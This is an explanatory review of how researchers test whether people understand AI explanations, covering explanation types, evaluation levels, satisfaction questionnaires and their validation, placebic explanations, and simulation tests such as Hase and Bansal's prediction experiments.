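# Testing whether people understand AI explanations: surveys, interviews and cognitive tests

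## What it means to test whether someone understands a model

Explainable AI research aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems, especially neural networks, reach their outputs through so many numerical steps that nobody can follow them by reading the program. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation alongside the output, such as a chart, a rule, a few comparable cases or a passage of text. People who read the explanation may still not understand the system, so researchers test them with questionnaires, interviews and small cognitive tasks. What counts as understanding differs considerably between these methods.

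A bank's model might receive four facts about each loan applicant (monthly income, the sum requested, the length of the loan and past repayments) and output "approve" or "refuse". One applicant earns €2,500 a month, asks for €20,000 over five years, and missed a payment last year. The model refuses her. In the European Union, she can demand to know why. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that providing the algorithm is not enough. The court's press release does not include a test of whether the customer has understood.

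### Kinds of explanation

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) includes four common kinds in one loan experiment. The experiment used a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, and loan requests from a public set of 614.

One group of participants saw a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A bar chart showed facts that pushed towards refusal in purple and facts that pushed towards approval in green. The bar lengths came from SHAP, a method that uses a formula from game theory to calculate each fact's contribution as the average change in the output when that fact is added, taken over every order in which the facts could be added. For the bank's applicant, the longest purple bar might be for the missed payment. For images, such scores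 usually appear as a heatmap.

Another group saw a rule, such as "if the applicant has missed a payment and asks for more than €15,000, refuse". The rule came with its precision, which is how often the model's output matches the rule in the cases it fits, and its coverage, which is the share of all cases it fits. A third group saw the three past requests most similar to the current one, with the model's output for each. The last kind is the counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the request that would have had a different result. For example, the same applicant might have been approved for €14,000. The Court of Justice suggested giving people similar information about how far different data would have changed the outcome.

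Language models can also provide explanations in their own words. A self-explanation is a language model's account of why it gave an answer. Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of the field, lists such text among the established techniques, alongside feature attributions and counterfactuals. The model generates this text itself, whereas the other two are computed from the model by a separate method.

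The loan explanations above are all local, meaning that each explains one decision. Global explanations describe the whole model, for instance by ranking the facts that matter most across all applicants. A person who sees only local explanations has to generalise from them to form a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why.

That idea can be false even when she has read everything carefully, because explanations can be wrong. Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that methods that approximate a complex model after training rarely capture its workings in full, and that the people who receive the results cannot check them. Suppose the chart puts the missed payment first, but the model relied on the length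 of the loan. The applicant may read the chart correctly and still expect the wrong things of the model. A test of whether she understands the model therefore has to score her answers against the model, not the explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the usual classification of ways to evaluate an explanation. It has three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

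In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For the bank, loan officers could handle live applications, or lawyers could look for discrimination in past refusals, with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. Success is strong evidence because the experiment measures how well the system serves its intended purpose. However, these experiments take experts' time and are hard to design, and a result about loan officers may not apply to doctors.

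Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simplified task. Lay participants might sort invented applications for a few minutes each. They are cheaper to pay and easier to find in large numbers, and the researcher can vary one factor at a time, such as reading time. The weakness is that participants do a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision people would really face. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a simplified task keep the essence of the real one, and they list the question of which factors a designer must preserve as an open problem.

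At the functionally-grounded level, a computer scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few facts it mentions or how correct it is, and no people take part. This avoids the expense of recruiting people and the wait for ethics approval, and it suits immature methods or cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. But a shorter explanation is better only if brevity helps people, which is a claim about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate once human experiments have validated the property, so its scores depend on evidence from the levels that involve people.

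### Saying that one understands and showing it

Even at the human-grounded level, an experimenter can measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand (usually as a rating), or demonstrated understanding, which is what they can show. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, measures both. Participants answered six test questions, and the share of correct answers was the objective measure. For the subjective measure, they rated their agreement with two statements both before and after the questions, but the analysis used only the later ratings. The timing matters because people tend to think they understand how something works better than they do until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

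Two kinds of test question recur in this research. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input:

> An applicant earns €3,000 a month, asks for €10,000 over three years and has never missed a payment. Will the model approve or refuse the loan?

The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is mistaken about the applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the person has already seen one input and its output, and predicts the output for a changed input:

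> The model refused the applicant who asked for €20,000 over five years. If she asked for €12,000 and nothing else changed, what would the model output?

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the second task in reverse. The participant is told the desired output and must say what to change to get it, though they allow for "related variants". In either version, counterfactual simulation requires the participant to work out the answer, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives it to them. If an experimenter shows someone a counterfactual explanation and then asks about the same change, the question tests little more than whether they read the explanation.

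People can score well on such questions without understanding the model. If the model refuses seven applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "refuse" will be right about 70% of the time. Common sense about money also helps, since most people would guess that missed payments count against an applicant. Baer and colleagues ruled out prior knowledge by having participants classify artificial curves. If the subject is familiar, as loans are, a prediction score is informative only when compared with the scores of people who answered the same questions without the explanation.

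Some objective scores don't measure understanding of the model either. Cau and Spano had 288 people accept or reject loan requests, and counted a decision as accurate when it matched the true outcome in the data. Participants found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand, yet these improved accuracy, partly because people who saw them followed the AI more often when it was right. This is useful evidence that explanations can improve decisions even when people rate them as harder to understand, but it doesn't establish that participants understood the model, because someone can follow good advice without knowing how it was produced.

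### One ability or several

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* for treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six clusters. The discussion so far has treated it as a single thing that a test detects or misses. The six clusters are easy to apply to the loan model.

- Recognizing is grasping what a piece of information refers to, for instance that a purple bar counts towards refusal.
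- Assessing is judging accurately when an output, or the basis for it, is inadequate. Spotting errors belongs here.
- Predicting is anticipating what the model will output.
- Intervening is acting on the system to reach a goal, as when the applicant works out what to change in her next request, or a developer alters the model.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output or describing how the parts of the system produce it, which includes stating the model's rule.
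- Designing is specifying a whole system that meets given requirements.

Speith and colleagues arrange these abilities in a pyramid because the later ones tend to demand more, with intervening and explaining on the same level. They do not claim that each ability presupposes the ones beneath it. A clerk who has watched a model make a thousand decisions may predict the next one well but be unable to say what the model bases them on. An auditor can see that a particular refusal is absurd without being able to predict any others. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Forward simulation therefore tests only one ability, and a good score on it is weak evidence of the rest.

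Different people also need different abilities. The refused applicant mostly wants to know whether the refusal was fair, which requires assessing, and how to get a loan next time, which requires intervening. She doesn't need to be able to design a credit model.

Defining understanding by abilities raises two objections that matter for testing. The first is that someone might understand but lack the ability, for example because they can't find the right words. On this view, abilities result from understanding but are not what it consists of. Speith and colleagues largely concede the point, but reply that they want a notion researchers can use, not a definition of what understanding ultimately is. Testers still face the problem that a participant who fails to state the rule may only have phrased it badly. The second objection is that people can display an ability without understanding, by parroting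 an explanation or by luck. Researchers can address this with better questions, such as asking participants to restate the explanation in their own words or predict the model's output for a range of changed cases. Someone who guesses has an even chance of getting one approve-or-refuse question right, but only about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row.

Others have since used the account, sometimes in a cruder form. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, uses the working definition that a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several" of the abilities. Taken literally, this definition implies that an applicant who can read the word "refuse" on a screen already understands. Speith and colleagues would call that a very limited form of understanding. It seems better to ask which ability each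 test measured.

### Trust and satisfaction

Trust, meaning a willingness to rely on the model, is also different from understanding. Baer and colleagues note that an explanation can raise people's trust in an AI without improving their understanding of how it works. Understanding should sometimes lower trust, as when the applicant discovers that the model gives great weight to something irrelevant. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a paper on building a questionnaire, cites earlier comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

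Satisfaction, too, can fail to reflect understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to start drawing a US public pension, in ten practice scenarios and then ten test scenarios. During practice, a third got no explanations. Another third got informative ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. The rest got placebic explanations, which are worded like explanations but carry no information about the decision, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. On the test, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The informative and placebic groups, the only ones with an AI agent, reported statistically equivalent satisfaction with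 it.

The result is narrower than it looks, because the items on satisfaction with the agent included "I enjoyed the AI agent", which few would take for a measure of understanding. Ratings of whether the explanations had helped did track performance. The correlation between rating and error was −0.32, so the ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in error. Speith and colleagues would rule out self-reports entirely because they cannot distinguish people who understand from people who only feel that they do. That seems right for judging one person, but across a large group, a rating that correlates with performance still provides some information. How much depends on the wording of the item and on the task.

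### How often researchers test people

Most papers on explainable AI include no tests with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some form of human study.

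The figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper entered the set of 253 only if it had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would have excluded a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 60 participants" without anyone reading it. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be imprecise and argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%.

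Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in a higher share of papers, 11%. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In a hand check of 25 answers, the researchers agreed with the language model on 88%. An older survey, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from top AI conferences included an evaluation with users. These counts cover different bodies of work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left out papers from human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. Human testing is the exception in all of the counts, but "fewer than 1%" is not a reliable estimate of how rare it is.

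The existing studies vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the method was explainable.

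## A questionnaire: the Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used questionnaire for explainable AI. People rate how much they agree with each of several statements, which is how psychologists usually measure attitudes. A single yes-or-no question would reveal little about how people find an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published the scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define explanation satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system", so the scale measures perceived understanding.

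### The eight items and the 2018 checks

People fill in the scale after they have worked with a system and received its explanations. They state how far they agree that:

1. from the explanation, they understand how the system works
2. the explanation is satisfying
3. it has sufficient detail
4. it seems complete
5. it tells them how to use the system
6. it is useful to their goals
7. it shows them how accurate the system is
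8. it lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Each answer is scored from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), with 3 for neutral, so the total runs from 8 to 40. Only the first item mentions understanding. Some of the others concern things a user can hardly judge. The refused loan applicant can say whether her chart seems complete, but she can't tell whether it omits a fact the model used.

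Hoffman and colleagues started with nine statements based on earlier psychological work about what makes explanations good. At a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", which many of the 35 found confusing. It was also the only statement where agreement would count against the explanation.

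To summarise such votes, researchers use the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of reviewers and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful" votes in n, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. Even so, the average ratio was 0.43 among reviewers with doctorates, below the recommended minimum of 0.50 cited in the paper, and 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues considered this reasonably high agreement for a group of that size.

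They then reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how far the items in a set rise and fall together. If the items vary equally, it depends only on their number k and their average correlation r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between the scale's eight items. One of these figures is probably wrong, because for eight items an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43, and an average of 0.71 would give an alpha of 0.95. They also don't say whose answers they used. The only answers they had described by that point in the paper were the reviewers' votes on the items, which are not ratings of any explanation.

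In the last check, eight students and junior researchers at the first author's institute used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Experts wrote the good ones, and the study team wrote the bad ones to be sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with eight raters it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08). Some printed numbers are inconsistent here too. The average of 42.75 exceeds the 40-point maximum for eight items, so the raters may have used the nine-item version. The test statistic of .455 doesn't fit the p-value, although 4.55 would.

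Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale "is valid". In the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the team again bases its recommended methods partly on its own psychometric evaluations.

Baer and colleagues write that the scale "has not been psychometrically validated". They used five of its items in their experiment with artificial curves, but treated the answers as exploratory and analysed each item separately. Their statement is compatible with that of Hoffman and colleagues, who used "valid" to mean that specialists found the items relevant and that the scores tended to separate good explanations from bad ones. Psychometric validation normally includes several further steps, most of which require answers from many users. Baer and colleagues don't list what is missing, but they are right that the scale hasn't been validated by that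 standard.

### How researchers validate a scale

Developing a questionnaire begins with finding out what its items should cover. Schuff, Adel and Vu designed the six-item scale in *Perceived System Predictability* to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. They asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned prediction unprompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict an AI system. The team used these answers and a theory of uncertainty to write 60 candidate items.

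Other teams draw mainly on the literature and existing questionnaires, as Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues did for *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). Their scale measures how well people understand the facts that a model takes as input. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may know what "income" means in the explanation but not what the bank means by "character".

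Borrowing items from an existing questionnaire is quick, but an item written for one purpose may not suit another. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller borrowed heavily for the System Causability Scale, which they introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2020) and modelled on a usability questionnaire from 1986. The scale has ten items on whether an explanation gives its user a causal understanding, and the score is the total divided by the maximum of 50. One of the old items was that most people would learn to use the system very quickly, and in the new scale this became that most people "would learn to understand the explanations very quickly". They illustrated the scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart-risk calculator, which gave a score of 0.86.

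The next step is expert review. For *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), Attanasio and Mortezapour had 15 experts vote on the ten items, translated into Italian. They counted only the votes for "necessary" and required a content validity ratio of at least 0.49. They removed the item about most people, which scored 0.08, roughly what eight votes out of 15 would give. They offer no reason beyond the score, but the item does require respondents to guess about other people's learning. They kept the item on whether the explanations helped with understanding causality, with a reported ratio of 0.55. That ratio is impossible with 15 votes, because eleven in favour would give 0.47, which is below the threshold, and twelve would give 0.60.

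Schuff and colleagues had six experts rate their 60 items for relevance and clarity, then removed eight as irrelevant and 13 as unclear, and added one new item.

Experts can tell whether an item looks right but not how ordinary respondents will read it, which cognitive interviews are meant to find out. Schuff and colleagues had 20 online workers answer each item, rephrase it in their own words and explain how they had chosen their answer. Some who described their view as neutral had picked 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The researchers therefore labelled every point in words, such as "somewhat disagree", and tried the new version on five more people. Twelve items remained after the two rounds. Attanasio and Mortezapour had five students think aloud while they filled in the Italian questionnaire, and made only minor changes.

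Hoffman and colleagues describe no such interviews with users, though interviews could have improved the first item of their scale. When the loan applicant agrees that she understands how the system works, she circles the same number whether she means that she could follow the text, that she knows which facts counted, or that she could predict the result for another applicant.

Once many people have answered, researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that examines which items rise and fall together and estimates how few underlying qualities could account for the pattern. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups of items from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis checks how well the data fit groups the researcher specified in advance. Rossberg and colleagues collected data from 1,440 participants for this purpose and ended up with two scales, one for numerical facts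 and one for categories, each with two factors. Schuff and colleagues had 200 people rate a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes, and cut their questionnaire from 12 items to six. They had expected three related aspects of predictability, but these correlated at about 0.9, so they recommend a single average score.

The result matters for anyone who adds the answers into a total score. Holzinger and colleagues write that people long assumed the 1986 usability questionnaire measured one thing, until a factor analysis found that it measured two, usability and ease of learning. Hoffman and colleagues report no factor analysis of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Two people may both score 30, one because the explanation seemed complete and the other because it helped with the task, and nobody has shown that their totals mean the same thing. Reporting the items separately,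 as Baer and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

None of these steps compares the answers with anything outside the questionnaire. Schuff and colleagues made two such comparisons. Their shape-sorting program had five versions that differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the program behaved. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, so the ratings did depend partly on how predictable the program was. In a second experiment, another 200 people studied a real program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its output for new sentences. Their ratings of predictability were related to how many predictions they got right, though not linearly.

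The outside measure a team picks determines what the scale is valid for. The questionnaire in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation* (2023) passed a comparison with a set of quantitative metrics rather than with what people could do. Rossberg and colleagues state that their scale captures self-reported perceptions and not objective comprehension. Attanasio and Mortezapour stopped after the interviews and advise caution until others have tested the scale's reliability. Some papers use "validation" to mean much less. In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers read their questionnaire about a cancer-prediction tool and discuss their disagreements before it went to doctors, and the paper calls this step questionnaire validation.

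### Why agreement between items is not enough

Suppose again that the applicant's chart wrongly puts the missed payment first. She finds the chart clear and plausible, so she strongly agrees that she understands the model, that the explanation is complete and that she knows when to trust the system. A second applicant finds the same chart confusing and disagrees with every statement. With enough respondents like these two, alpha would be close to 1 even though every confident answer would be wrong. Alpha is calculated only from the answers, so it cannot show whether respondents understand the model.

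The restaurant-review experiment provides a real example. The six predictability items had an extremely high alpha of 0.96 in the earlier study. When Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the program, people predicted it less well, but their ratings of its predictability did not fall. Explanations changed the ratings without changing how many predictions were correct. Only 25 people saw each level of noise, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in ratings. The team also gave participants an older questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.86, but only the team's own questionnaire had a significant association with correct predictions.

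People may form an overall impression of an explanation and rate each of its qualities accordingly. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) covers ratings of counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. Scenarios that scored well on one quality, such as completeness, tended to score well on others, such as trust. An overall impression would produce this pattern, but it could also mean that good explanations are good in every respect.

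### Ratings of explanations that explain nothing

Researchers can use placebic explanations, which contain no information, to test whether ratings depend on content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment at a library copy machine. A researcher asked people who were about to make copies if she could copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% did. When she said "because I have to make copies", a reason that adds no information, 93% did.

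Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI, using a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed that they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten with real explanations and two of the ten without any. Real explanations had some advantage, since four people in that group agreed strongly and nobody in the placebic group did. The groups were tiny, everyone had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues did not test what anybody had understood.

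The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues included such a test. The group with informative explanations made the smallest errors, but only its difference from the placebic group was statistically significant. Participants also earned a bonus, which shrank by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error. The informative group earned significantly larger bonuses than both of the other groups.

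Shymanski and colleagues wrote their own nine statements instead of using the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 7, and each measure was the average of the ratings for three statements.

| Measure | Example | Informative against placebic | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent" | Equivalent to within half a point | −0.07 |
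| Explanatory power | The explanations helped me understand the scenarios better | Neither different nor equivalent | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with practice | The practice prepared me well for the test | Neither different nor equivalent | −0.39 |

The row on explanatory power is the most relevant to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, whose first item is also about understanding. The result in that row is inconclusive. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings, and a larger sample might have confirmed the difference.

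The correlations also need to be read with care, because they may show that people remembered their scores rather than sensed how well they understood. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, and they filled in the survey after the test. Someone who had just seen that they did badly had good reason to say that the practice had not prepared them.

Empty or misleading explanations do not always impress people. Shymanski and colleagues expected people given placebic explanations to be more satisfied with the practice than those given none, but found no significant difference. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. People given explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanations.

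### What the word "understand" refers to

Part of the difficulty is that "understand" has several meanings in questionnaires. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). They included only studies with a working AI model and excluded those whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging breast cancer predictions. They note that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance, but define and measure them in different ways, and that the field has not agreed on a framework.

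Questionnaire items about understanding can refer to different things. The System Causability Scale, which Alabi and colleagues used for their cancer tool, includes "I understood the explanations within the context of my work", which is about the explanation, while the first item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is about the system behind it. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* makes a further distinction between items about the output, such as "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying", and items about how the output came about, such as "I can explain how the system generated its output". Answers to these two kinds of item formed separate factors in an earlier pilot study, so respondents seem to tell them apart.

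A doctor who uses the heart-risk calculator could agree with one item and disagree with the other. She knows what a 20% risk over ten years means for her patient, but she may not know how much of it comes from cholesterol and how much from age. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, she can recognise the output but not explain it. A study that reports "high understanding" based on the first kind of item has not shown that anyone understands the model.

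### The case for asking people

Questionnaires remain popular partly because they take little time and effort. Participants can give eight ratings in a minute or two, and the researcher can score them without using the model. For a prediction test, someone has to prepare new inputs, obtain the model's outputs and find participants who will work through them all, which is difficult when the participants are doctors on shift.

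Because questionnaires cost little to run, it is also easy to publish weak evidence from them. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people reviewed loan decisions under four conditions, about four people per condition. Interactive explanations received the highest ratings for trust and explainability, and the paper presents this as evidence that they improve trust. The study did not require participants to show that they understood either of the two models, one of which was deliberately flawed. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the system deserves it, and ratings alone cannot show whether an explanation does this.

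A better argument is that satisfaction matters in itself. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest in *Motivated to learn* (2022) that the pleasant feeling of a good explanation may motivate people to inquire further. An applicant who finds her explanation useless may not bother to appeal, even if it contains everything she needs. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommended a separate measure for each of these stages and did not intend the scale to replace a test.

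Schuff and colleagues defend ratings with an example from teaching. In a study of university classes, students who actively solved problems learned more than students who listened to a lecture, but felt they had learned less. The extra effort made them think they were doing badly, which could have reduced their motivation. Exam scores alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but the researchers needed the students' ratings to find out why students might resist the method.

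## Predicting the model's output before and after seeing explanations

Simulation tests measure how well people understand AI explanations by having them predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed one in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to measure how much the explanations themselves contribute to a person's score. Later tests are more controlled, including a 2022 test with images and a 2026 experiment in which Baer and colleagues set how correct the explanations were.

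### Two tasks and five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal trained one neural network to label excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another to predict from facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The first was right 81% of the time and the second 83%.

Each participant worked with one kind of explanation at a time:

- LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Participants saw five words or facts and their weights.
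- Anchor gives a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies.
- The prototype method classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one.
- The decision boundary method gives a counterfactual explanation, one edit at a time.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal dropped three of them, and ten took the test again with a new dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests.

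The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's output.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

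The counterfactual simulation test had no separate learning phase. Participants saw each input with its true answer and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. In the second round, they repeated the same items with an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

### What a simulation test has to rule out

An explanation can reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who saw one next to a test input could copy the estimate. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations only for the learning examples. They could show explanations during the counterfactual test because these concerned the original input, and participants had to predict the output for an edited version.

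Participants can also predict the model's output well because they know the task, even if they don't understand the model. Suppose a participant is excellent at guessing from people's records who earns more than $50,000 but has no idea how the model works. She sees 20 records, and the model is right about 16 of them. If she gives the true answer every time, she matches the model on those 16 and scores 80%.

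Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test inputs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Her strategy now matches the model on 10 of 20 records, no better than chance. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

The real networks were right more than four times in five, so a score on the balanced items doesn't show how well people would predict the model's output on ordinary inputs.

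The last main control is the baseline. Hase and Bansal measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after − accuracy before

If the participant who scored 80% on the unbalanced records learned nothing from the explanations, she would presumably score 80% again, and the effect would be zero. On the balanced records, she might learn from the explanations that the model gives too much weight to long working hours. If this helped her predict four of its mistakes without losing any other points, her correct predictions would rise from 10 to 14, and the effect would be 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points.

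Everyone working on the same dataset saw the same items, so no method had an easier set. Participants also had to answer every item. If they could have skipped some, an explanatory rule that covers only a few easy cases would have looked better than it is.

Participants in the forward test also studied the examples a second time, so Hase and Bansal aren't quite right that any improvement must come from the explanations. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much the extra study helped. People also may not use the explanations they see. In a counterfactual simulation task in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), some participants found successful strategies that did not rely on the explanations. Researchers still use the two-round design, for instance to test language models in *Do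 LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

### Few clear effects

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Without this baseline, researchers would have attributed all of that accuracy to the explanations.

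The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval. The table includes every response twice, once by dataset and once by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
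| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold, LIME on incomes and the prototype method in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant, and even these are uncertain. With 20 comparisons, one would be significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. Some combinations of dataset and method also had only about three full tests, which is very few for estimating how much people differ.

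The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. The composite method's true effect on reviews could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

One of their failed items shows how an explanation can be true and still not help people predict the model's output. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model labelled it negative. Anchor's rule for the original was just that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The rule didn't apply to the edited version, so it gave participants no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this item were correct. The edits also produced phrases that no reviewer would write, such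 as "vibrant with devoid events", though Hase and Bansal argue that a model has to produce an output for such inputs too.

### Ratings and correct predictions

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME had the highest average on both datasets, 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for incomes, although it had a clear effect only on incomes. The composite method came second on both, averaging 5.1 on incomes, where accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

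Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual predictions in the second round of the counterfactual test, where participants rated an explanation and then made a prediction. Compared with a rating of 4, a rating of 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Both intervals include zero, so the ratings did not demonstrably predict whether a participant would be right.

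Hase and Bansal caution that they have not ruled out a relationship between ratings and accuracy. Their data can't exclude a gain of five points in accuracy for each step in rating, which would be substantial over a seven-point scale. The analysis also compares ratings with accuracy after the explanation rather than with the improvement in accuracy, so someone who rated an explanation highly and answered correctly might have already known the answer.

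### Heatmaps for wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, extended the test to images, with 1,150 online workers. They criticise designs in which the same people see the same items first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve through practice. So they put each participant in one of eight groups. One group saw no explanations, six saw heatmaps from different methods, and one saw control heatmaps, which highlighted visually striking parts of the picture without using the model. If the control heatmaps had helped as much as the real ones, the benefit might have come from looking at the pictures more closely.

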